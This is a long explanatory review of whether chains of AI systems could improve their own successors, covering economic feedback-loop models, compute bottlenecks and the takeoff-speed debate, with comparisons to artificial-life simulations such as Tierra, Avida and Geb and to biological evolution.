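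#### Crossing the threshold and falling back

R can also fall again. In Burtsev's scenarios, x approaches a frontier, the most that the current way of building AI can deliver, and σ grows without limit as x nears it. As long as the recursive gain stays finite, R must eventually drop below 1. In one scenario, with the frontier at x = 1, R starts at 0.75, passes 1 at about x = 0.11, peaks at about 1.06 and is below 1 again from about x = 0.30. Although this episode is brief and weak, the system reaches x = 0.5, Burtsev's stand-in for human-level general intelligence, after about 13 years instead of 24.

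A new architecture or training method could move the frontier outwards and start another episode. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise expects frictions to bend accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve in any finite system, but says that nobody knows when this would happen for AI research.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast capability can grow. If an improvement takes time τ to raise research productivity, a small extra gain in capability can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle, however much money and computing power the laboratory adds. With R = 1.2 and a cycle of six months, the extra gain needs almost two years to double. Eth and Davidson point out that the cycle might shrink. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But to shorten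 its runs, the laboratory has to use some of its efficiency gains for speed instead of capability.

R can exceed 1 for a group of laboratories even when it is below 1 for each of them. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gets another 0.4 from the other's, the combined R is 1.1. A study of one laboratory's feedback loop could then find that improvements die out, while the industry accelerates.

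None of this shows what R is today. Burtsev chose the values of a and of the frontier's steepness to produce different kinds of behaviour, and neither has been measured directly. A fast-rising benchmark score doesn't help much in estimating R, because a large budget can produce rapid progress with R below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 accelerates too slowly to notice.

### Adding up the feedback loops

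Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attempt a measurement. They build their condition from elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Let A now be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability. The basic version needs three elasticities:

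- u is the effect of A on the rate of further algorithmic improvement when AI's capabilities stay the same. Diminishing returns make it small.
- v is the effect of AI's capabilities on that rate.
- w is the effect of A on AI's capabilities.

One feedback loop runs directly from A to its own rate of improvement and has strength u. The other runs from A through capabilities to the rate of improvement, and its strength is the product v · w. With human labour and computing power fixed, progress accelerates if the loops add up to more than 1:

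u + v · w > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the rate of improvement divided by A. When A rises by one per cent, the growth rate rises only if the rate of improvement rises by more than one per cent. For example, u = 0.2, v = 0.3 and w = 2 give a total of 0.8, so the growth rate falls. If v were 0.5, the total would be 1.2 and the growth rate would rise.

#### Fifteen per cent needed, nine estimated

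Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that they can use existing data. Acceleration requires r · n · w > 1, where r is the return to research, as before, n is the effect of capabilities on research effort, and w is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities. They take r to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. To estimate w, they define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. This gives w ≈ 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

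The remaining term, n, must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Over 4.5 points, that compounds to roughly a doubling, so doubling efficiency doubles research effort. With r = 1, that is just enough to double efficiency again.

They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be at least ninefold to meet the condition.

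The 9 per cent is probably too high for the period it covers. It relies on engineers' impressions of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely overestimates. It also treats a gain in people's work as a gain in all research effort, although research needs computing power too. And the fourfold figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one in the other half of the calculation. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, so the most recent value could be well above the average.

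The 15 per cent is no more certain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models, and one of ten times a year for all AI software. With everything else unchanged, the requirement would be about 18 per cent at the first rate and about 7 per cent at the second, which is below the estimated 9. Research inputs have probably grown faster since companies began giving more computing power to coding agents, which would raise the requirement. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computing power, although some algorithmic advances only help in very large training runs.

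In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration also predates METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That finding alone wouldn't show that the condition is met, because computing power and staff had not stayed fixed.

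#### Narrow abilities and growth spurts

The only AI abilities that matter for the condition are those needed to improve algorithms. A system could be far below human level at most other things and still keep such a loop going. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration confined to easily checked work, such as coding and optimisation, is more likely than a broad one.

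Narrow abilities limit the gains, though. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. The loop would accelerate at first and then stall because AI couldn't improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and it may be the most realistic way for a below-human system to fail.

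### Running out of experiments

AI researchers, human or not, need computing power to test their ideas. Adding researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, because they can choose and design experiments better, but perhaps only up to a point. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, s, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If s is 0, the inputs are useless without each other, like left and right shoes. If s is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, however much of the other is available. If s is above 1, there is no such limit.

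In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider how s affects growth when AI can fully replace a human researcher and hardware is fixed. If s is above 1, explosive growth is possible as long as returns to research are high enough. If s is below 1, it is possible only if each advance makes the next proportional advance easier to find. Under that condition, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

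They then estimated s from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers. When they measured experiments by raw computing power, s was 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought much more of it per employee, as they would if it were a good replacement for people. When they instead counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest models a company could afford, s was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest models had grown so fast that each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies had spent a growing share of their money on such experiments.

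The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it determines how many large experiments a company could run.

The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. If small ones are enough, better algorithms reduce the computing power each one needs, so fixed hardware can run more of them every year. This benefit disappears if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because those models grow as fast as the savings. Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic about small experiments, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of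 its computing power. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that the ability to extrapolate from small experiments changes the condition for an explosion only if AI keeps getting better at it.

Even an intermediate case can prevent acceleration. If s is 1 and computing power has about twice the weight of labour in research, doubling AI labour counts for only a third as much as doubling everything. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, this would divide the effective return to research by about three, bringing it below 1. A bottleneck might take a long time to matter, however. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that the length of an acceleration depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other. Epoch knew of no good estimate of this.

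Limited computing power is probably a bigger problem for below-human systems than for expert ones, because a system that makes up for poor judgement by trying everything needs more computing power.

### When AI does only part of the work

Many growth models measure research effort with a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this absurd for AI research, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo a leading researcher. He instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do while people have to do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so neglecting a few limits overall progress.

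AI never takes over every task in this model, but the share left to people can keep shrinking, so a fixed human staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the work and has unlimited computing power for it. Research output could then be at most ten times what the staff could achieve alone if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (s) is 0, but up to about 370 times at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61. Below-human AI could therefore greatly increase research output, with the limit depending on how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest.

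Tadepalli proves that acceleration can sustain itself only if two conditions hold. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because otherwise a fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more tasks. AI must also keep taking over new tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Each condition has its own return, which must exceed 1, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. His central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over new tasks.

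When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases, which suggests that the remaining human tasks may not be what stops an acceleration.

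That conclusion depends on a strong assumption about which tasks remain. Tadepalli ranks tasks only by how long they take a skilled person, and he assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. The length of task that AI can handle has been doubling every few months, so the human share falls quickly in his calculation. But tasks that need research judgement can be short. Deciding to abandon a project, for example, may take an hour. If AI improves more slowly at judgement than at handling longer tasks, his estimate of how fast it takes over new tasks is too high.

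The model also keeps the human staff throughout. If nobody did the tasks that AI can't do, research output would be zero. So Tadepalli shows how systems that fall short of people could sustain an acceleration while working with a fixed number of people, but not how they could build successors on their own.

### Agents that reach only the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) covers the case of AI working alone. In the model, possible improvements are apples at different heights on a tree. People can reach all of them, but slowly, while agents pick quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height. If 40 per cent of the remaining improvements are within an agent's reach, no amount of spending on that agent will find the other 60 per cent. Even if an agent's first week is as productive as a person's, its second may produce almost nothing. On a small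 training task, agents' gains did flatten out after a few thousand dollars of spending.

A higher budget therefore can't replace a better agent for long. But the improvements that agents pick may include improvements to agents, and then the next generation reaches higher. Let λ be the agents' reach, with human reach set to 1. F(λ) is the share of all improvements at or below that height, and f(λ) is how densely improvements hang exactly there. Each generation picks everything it can reach, and β is the reach that the next generation gains per unit of improvements picked. If people pick nothing,

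next λ = β · (F(λ) − m),

where m is a minimum harvest needed before agents are any use at all.

A small rise in reach gives the agents access to f(λ) times that amount in new improvements, which raise the next generation's reach by β · f(λ) times the original rise. Cunningham and Shetty call progress self-sustaining when β · f(λ) is above 1. Strictly, this is the condition for each gain to be larger than the last, and a chain can still move forward for a while without meeting it.

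In this example, F(λ) = 2λ − λ², so improvements are dense near λ = 0 and thin out towards human reach. Both chains start at a reach of 0.2, and m is zero.

| Generation | Reach with β = 0.6 | Reach with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Both columns start with the same agents, far below human reach. With β = 0.6, their successors stall at a third of human reach. With β = 1, they approach human reach within a few generations, although the gains start shrinking after the third. They stop at 1 only because this example has no improvements above that level.

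Agents that started with a reach of only 0.01 would arrive at the same limits, but later. So this version of the model has no minimum competence, and the limit depends on the density of improvements and the value of β. People can raise the plateau by finding improvements beyond the agents' reach. If they had already found half of those, the chain with β = 0.6 would level off at about 0.54.

A minimum harvest creates a threshold. With β = 1 and m = 0.1, agents that start at a reach of 0.1 produce successors with a reach of 0.09, then 0.07, so in practice the developer would keep the old version and the chain would stop. If agents start at 0.2, their successors climb to about 0.89. The threshold is 0.11, a minimum competence much like the one von Neumann suspected. It varies with β, so it isn't a fixed property of machines. It rises to 0.17 with β = 0.8 and falls to 0.08 with β = 1.5. All three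 thresholds are well below human reach.

Cunningham and Shetty present the dynamic model as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured f or β. They expect agents to do best where trials take few resources, such as improving prompts and harnesses, and worst in the initial training of large models. They leave out the possibility that a discovery high in the tree exposes new improvements lower down. If this happens often, agents may keep finding useful work for much longer than the model implies, but they would depend on somebody else to make the higher discoveries.

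### Would the threshold be noticeable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, expects AI to contribute little to its own improvement for a long time, until it reaches a critical point. Some system then becomes good enough for its improvements to build on one another, and its capability rises very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, arguing that progress accumulates from many small contributions by many people and firms, so a single system improving itself would have to outpace everyone else combined.

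Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took over the gradualist side, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. Before any AI is excellent at improving AI, others will be mediocre at it, and those will already have changed the world considerably. The apple-picking model gives this some support, because a very capable agent's weaker predecessors will already have picked the low branches, leaving it less to gain at once.

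Progress can be gradual even if there is a threshold. In Burtsev's model, nothing visible happens when R passes 1. In his scenario where R peaks at 1.06 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain in capability could grow by at most about 12 per cent a year. Yudkowsky's expectation requires R to climb far above 1 soon after crossing it. This could happen if a single missing ability were holding everything else back, because when tasks complement each other, the last few matter most. It could also happen if many improvements were just beyond the agents' abilities.

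Hanson's argument is about whether one system will leave the rest behind. If improvements spread between laboratories, that would be less likely, but acceleration wouldn't be, because the industry as a whole can pass the threshold while every single laboratory is below it.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views differ on what a stalled chain of below-human AI systems would mean. On Christiano's view, progress normally begins with chains of mediocre improvers, and their gains should increase gradually as the systems get better. On Yudkowsky's view, such chains may stall one after another and reveal very little about the system that finally succeeds. Repeatedly measuring how much each new model raises research productivity could help distinguish the two views. A steady climb from 9 per cent per point towards 15 would fit Christiano's better, while a long flat stretch followed by a jump would fit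 Yudkowsky's.

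## Artificial-life simulations: where open-ended evolution stalls

Chains of AI successors are still too short to show what happens after thousands of generations. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies living systems by imitating them in software, have run chains that long with much simpler programs. In a typical experiment, a small program copies itself inside a simulated computer and sometimes makes an error. The copies compete for memory and processing time, so versions that leave more copies become more common. Researchers write the first program and the rules of its world, but they don't choose the changes.

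The changes in artificial-life simulations are random, so producing new versions takes no competence. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine showed that random changes could in principle lead to more complex machines, and in the simulations they sometimes do lead to more complexity for a while.

Artificial-life researchers hope to see open-ended evolution, but they have no agreed definition of it. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, sort the existing definitions into four groups: continual production of novelty, evolution without an upper bound, continual growth in complexity, and open-endedness as the essence of life. They consider endless novelty necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient. Endless growth in complexity seems to be sufficient but not required, since bacteria, for example, have kept producing new forms without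 becoming much more complex.

A system can meet any of these definitions without improving by anybody's standard. Evolution has no particular objective, while a company building a successor usually has several. A simulation could therefore be open-ended and still useless as a model of AI progress. But a simulation that has stopped producing anything new has also stopped improving.

### Tierra: parasites, shrinking programs and longer ones

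*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the best-known early system, which is filled with self-copying programs. Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks it. Ray therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which a program finds a place in memory by searching for a matching pattern instead of using a numbered address. The programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors.

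Ray's ancestor program has 80 instructions and does nothing except reproduce. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit can turn the ancestor program into the parent of a parasite. A short pattern marks the start of the ancestor's copying routine, and the flip changes it into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions and produces an offspring of that length, which has no copying routine. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but programs in Tierra can run each other's code, so when the offspring searches for a copying routine, it finds a neighbour's and uses that.

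Other kinds of program evolved that Ray had not designed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code, and drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included programs that could reproduce only by cooperating with similar programs nearby, and later 27-instruction cheaters that exploited this cooperation.

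Many programs also shrank. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times faster than the ancestor. Whether programs shrink depends on how the system shares out processor time. With equal shares, a short program finishes each copy sooner. When Ray made the shares proportional to length, short programs lost this advantage. Programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800 and did not go much beyond that. When he favoured large programs, they usually stopped growing in the upper hundreds, though one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

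Ray called this evolution open-ended, but longer programs are not necessarily more complex, since much of their code may do nothing. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how many of a program's instructions matter by working out how far they could vary without changing how the program interacts with others. Over a run of six billion executed instructions, program length rose from 80 to as much as 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor's complexity was equivalent to about 70 instructions, while that of a 397-instruction program from a little over halfway through the run was about 34.

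*The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* reports another experiment with no open-ended growth, and suggests measuring the complexity of the whole ecosystem rather than of individual programs. The network of relationships among programs might get richer even as the programs get simpler. But Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, points out that most new types in Tierra drove earlier ones extinct. The first parasites coexisted with their hosts in a new way, but after that, new types kept replacing old ones and the ecosystem expanded little.

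### Avida: what happens when the intermediate steps earn nothing

Avida is a similar system in which programs also get extra processing time for doing logic on strings of 32 bits. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how EQU, the most difficult of nine logic functions, evolves. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction in Avida's language is "not and", and a program must apply it at least five times to compute EQU. Computing EQU correctly makes a program run 32 times faster, while computing one of the simplest functions doubles its speed.

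Each population had 3,600 programs, all descended from an ancestor that could only copy itself. Lenski and colleagues varied only the rewards.

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was essential, but EQU did not evolve when none of them was rewarded. The populations with a reward only for EQU failed even though they tried more genotypes, about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million in the populations with all nine rewards. They failed because selection could not favor a program that was halfway to EQU over one that had made no progress.

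The successful paths were rarely direct. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, one mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so that path had depended on it. A loop that accepts only immediate improvements would have discarded the ancestor carrying that mutation. This is one reason some coding agents archive versions that don't currently score best.

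Readers may suspect that rewarding useful intermediate steps made the result too easy to reach. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That's fair as biology, but for chains of AI successors it matters who supplies the steps, and in Avida the researchers did. They also supplied an end point. Once a lineage performs all nine functions, it can gain further only by copying itself more efficiently, and the lineage they traced had reached this stage for good by the 306th of its 344 genetic changes. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* similarly criticizes Avida for needing outside tasks to keep evolution from stagnating, because its programs don't interact directly.

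### Loops that mostly change size

Some researchers have looked for evolution in cellular automata, grids like von Neumann's in which every cell follows the same local rule. Hiroki Sayama's evoloops, published in 1999, are loops of cells that reproduce, collide and produce variants. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, they were the first such system with true Darwinian evolution. In these grids, neighbours can interfere with any part of an organism, whereas Tierra's processors are outside the world in which its programs evolve.

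Sayama acknowledges in *Self-Replicating Worms That Increase Structural Complexity through Gene Transmission* that evolution in cellular automata had until then changed only the size of self-replicating loops. His own loops got smaller, while Chou and Reggia's grew until the grid ran out of room, after which small loops took over again.

Later work found more variety. *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise* (Salzberg and Sayama) reports that the number of possible evoloop genotypes grows combinatorially with loop size, and that complexity increased to a limited extent in hostile environments. But *Open-Ended Evolution in Cellular Automata Worlds* (Andras) notes that evolution in these worlds always converges on the same kind of dominant species.

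Sayama then replaced the loops with worms that can branch and pass genes to one another when they collide. The worms' average length and branching increased at first and then levelled off. The crowded worms contained many genes but had no room to grow the shapes these genes encoded. There were often free grid cells nearby, but a worm in a cellular automaton can't shift sideways into them, as a molecule in a living cell could.

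### A test for unbounded evolution

Researchers can easily be impressed by novelty in their own simulation. To compare systems more objectively, *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed statistics that can be calculated from just a record of when each component appears and disappears. A component could be a genotype in a simulation or a family of species in the fossil record.

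- The activity of component i at time t, written aᵢ(t), is its age. It drops to zero when the component goes extinct.
- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components that exist at time t.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the aᵢ(t), divided by D(t).
- New activity is the same sum over only those components that have recently lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful, again divided by D(t).

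Suppose there are three genotypes, aged 2, 5 and 11, and ages from 4 to 6 count as new but probably useful. Then diversity is 3, mean activity is (2 + 5 + 11)/3 = 6, and new activity is 5/3, or about 1.7.

Some genotypes last a long time by luck. To correct for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation. Whenever a creature is born, a random member of the shadow population reproduces, and whenever one dies, a random shadow member dies. The shadow has the same births, deaths and mutation rate as the simulation but no selection. Ages that are common in the simulation and rare in its shadow indicate adaptation, so the window for new activity lies around the age at which the two distributions cross. The researchers also subtract the shadow's activity from the simulation's.

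They then sort evolving systems into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every neutral shadow |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

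Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, the frequency of interactions and the resources agents needed to stay alive, but its diversity always stayed bounded. In two large fossil data sets, one covering 7,111 families and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, diversity trended upward. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system yet belonged with the fossils in class 3, the class for unbounded evolutionary activity.

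The comparison somewhat favours the fossils. They have no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues treated a family's presence in the record as evidence that it was well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. Their definition of "unbounded" requires the highest value so far to keep growing forever, at least in proportion to time, which no finite record can establish. A quantity that grew logarithmically would count as bounded, even though it would eventually exceed any number.

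### Geb passes, and so does a toy

Alastair Channon's simulation Geb has no outside measure of fitness. Its agents live on a 20-by-20 grid, with at most one per square. Each has a small neural network that develops from its genes and takes its inputs from neighbouring agents' networks. The outputs make the agent move, turn, and mate with or kill the agent in front of it. Selection results entirely from these interactions, so the traits that make an agent successful change as its neighbours evolve.

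In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to reach class 3. He thought the prudent next step was to look for faults in the test. His fuller account, *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, criticises how the test corrects for chance and introduces a different correction. Geb passed the revised test as well.

Maley had meanwhile come close to passing the original test with a model so simple that it casts doubt on what passing means. Parasites spread over a grid of hosts that never change. Each parasite and host has a string of 32 bits, and a parasite does better the more of its bits match its host's. Maley stops the run when half the grid is full, so there is always empty territory nearby and diversity keeps rising. New activity rises too, but it is still below that of the neutral shadow when the runs end, so the model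 passes only if the two trends are extrapolated. Even then, no parasite can ever do better than matching all 32 bits. Maley found the model's success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than these statistics measure.

Andras later reported that a one-dimensional cellular automaton also met criteria based on those of Bedau and colleagues. But Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, applied the statistics to a mathematical model of an evolving ecology and found that the model's class depended on the mutation rate and never matched the biosphere's.

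The test isn't easy to fool. Channon describes experiments in which Stout and Spector tried and failed to pass his revised version with systems that were deliberately unlike life. With simple fitness functions, they found a trade-off between innovation and persistence. New things stop appearing if the target stays the same, and don't last if it keeps moving.

Still, Banzhaf and colleagues observe that the systems that pass have nothing like nature's diversity and complexity. The statistics measure how many components there are and how long they last, not what they can do. Geb's networks can't have more than 20 nodes, however long the simulation runs. A pass is decent evidence that adaptation hasn't stopped, but it does little to show that later agents are much more capable than earlier ones. Capability is what matters in a chain of AI successors, so Geb isn't a precedent for one continuing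 without limit.

### Why the simulations stall

Standish gives the most common explanation, that the programs adapt quickly to a simple environment and exhaust what it offers. As evidence, he cites work in which adding computational tasks to Avida made its programs more complex. Ray also tried a richer environment, moving Tierra from a small memory to a network of computers in the hope that the natural complexity of the internet would make its programs more complex. By the time Standish wrote, multicellular programs had persisted on the network, but they hadn't grown more complex.

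Even a rich environment won't sustain progress if the reward has a maximum. In Avida the maximum is nine functions, and in Maley's parasites it is 32 matching bits. Interaction between creatures could remove this limit, because each creature's success creates a new problem for the others. Interactions of this kind produced Tierra's most inventive period. But when Maley let the hosts evolve too, mutations that spread soon provoked countermeasures that made them useless, so little of the constant change accumulated. Channon quotes Stout and Spector, who say a better arrangement must always require something new while ensuring that "adaptive innovations remain adaptive".

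Nobody can rule out that the simulations were too short. Standish allows that real complexity may take much longer to build up than his run of six billion instructions. But the Avida populations with only one reward searched more than the successful ones and found nothing. An alphabet of 26 instructions gives about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of length 50, so no feasible increase in computing power would let a blind search cover a useful fraction of them. Extra computing power should help most where selection can already favour partial progress.

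The encoding, or how genes specify a creature, limits what evolution can reach. Square loops can vary in little besides size, and brittle machine code allows almost no change. A better encoding removes one obstacle, but it doesn't make selection favor new forms. Evoloops, for example, have a huge number of possible genotypes and still converge.

These explanations overlap, and most of them come from people examining a system after it had stalled. Avida's comparison is stronger evidence because only the rewards changed. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley took a similar approach in 2014 with Chromaria, a simulated world built to test four conditions that they thought necessary for open-ended evolution:

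1. A creature must meet some non-trivial minimum standard before it can reproduce.
2. New creatures must create new ways of meeting that standard.
3. The creatures themselves must determine how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in principle may limit their size and complexity.

In Chromaria, a coloured creature has to find a place with colours similar to its own. Once it settles, it becomes part of the landscape, and later creatures can settle on it. The standard stays the same, but there are more and more ways to meet it. Soros and Stanley compared the full world with versions that violated one of the conditions, and the restricted versions produced less lasting variety. This supports the view that the conditions matter in Chromaria, but doesn't show that they are sufficient there or anywhere else.

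### From random changes to informed ones

A language model can propose changes that are far better than random. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar and colleagues had a language model write programs for Core War, an old game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. In each round, the model had to write a program that could beat all the previous winners. The programs got better at beating human-written opponents that weren't used in the process. But programs from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, which looks like convergence on a good general strategy. The experiment ran for far fewer rounds than the thousands of generations in Avida, so it doesn't show that evolution with a language model lasts longer before it stalls.

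When Avida rewarded only EQU, 50 populations tried about a billion genotypes between them, and none evolved it. Lenski and colleagues wrote a program for EQU by hand, in 19 instructions. It couldn't copy itself, but adding it to a program that could would be ordinary engineering. A mediocre programmer, human or AI, could probably do this without any reward for the steps in between. So a proposer with some knowledge can cross gaps where blind variation gets no guidance, even if it isn't an expert in everything.

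Once a population could perform all nine functions, the same programmer would be little help, because only faster copying would bring any further reward. A tenth function, however ingenious, would have no more selective advantage than useless code. An AI system that improves its successors against a fixed benchmark faces the same limit when the benchmark is nearly solved. Its developers can keep the chain going by adding harder tests, as researchers added tasks to Avida, but further progress then depends partly on the developers' own competence.

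## Biological and cultural evolution as precedents

Evolution on Earth involved no understanding, yet it continued long enough to produce people, whereas simulated evolution has repeatedly stalled. This is the strongest argument that a chain of improvements can start with very little competence. If blind changes could lead from worms to human researchers, an AI system that knows a fair amount about machine learning should be able to build a better successor.

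The argument from evolution is usually used to show that human engineers can build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that they can, since evolution produced human intelligence without any engineers. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how much searching evolution needed and whether it succeeded only by luck. Both questions matter just as much for whether AI systems can keep building better successors.

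### How much searching it took

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They count neurons rather than animals, because testing an animal's intelligence means running its brain. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons, they would have 10²⁴ between them, and other animals might bring the total to 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Replaying a billion years of evolution in a single year would therefore take

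10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would require 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so reaching even the bottom of the range would have taken about a century at that pace.

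Engineers could avoid much of this work. They don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and they can select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to tell which. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. An AI company has to pay for every test, whereas evolution tested organisms in the real world for free.

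A system that improves an existing model doesn't have to repeat any of this history, so these figures don't predict the resources needed to build a successor. They show how much trial and error took the place of skill. Unlike an AI system that designs its successor, a worm contributed to its successors only by surviving and reproducing. The evolution of intelligence is therefore a precedent for the whole loop of variation and selection, but little evidence of what a designer as limited as a worm could do.

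### Would we know if evolution had been lucky?

The fact that evolution produced humans may be no evidence that blind search works reliably. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone asking about its origins would live on one of those planets.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. On one view, the self-indication assumption, your existence favours theories on which there are more observers. This supports the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that hardly any evidence could outweigh it. But anyone who accepts this view and assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it, which many people find hard to accept. On the rival view, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. All of them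 come from planets where intelligence evolved, so evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve has to come from something other than our existence.

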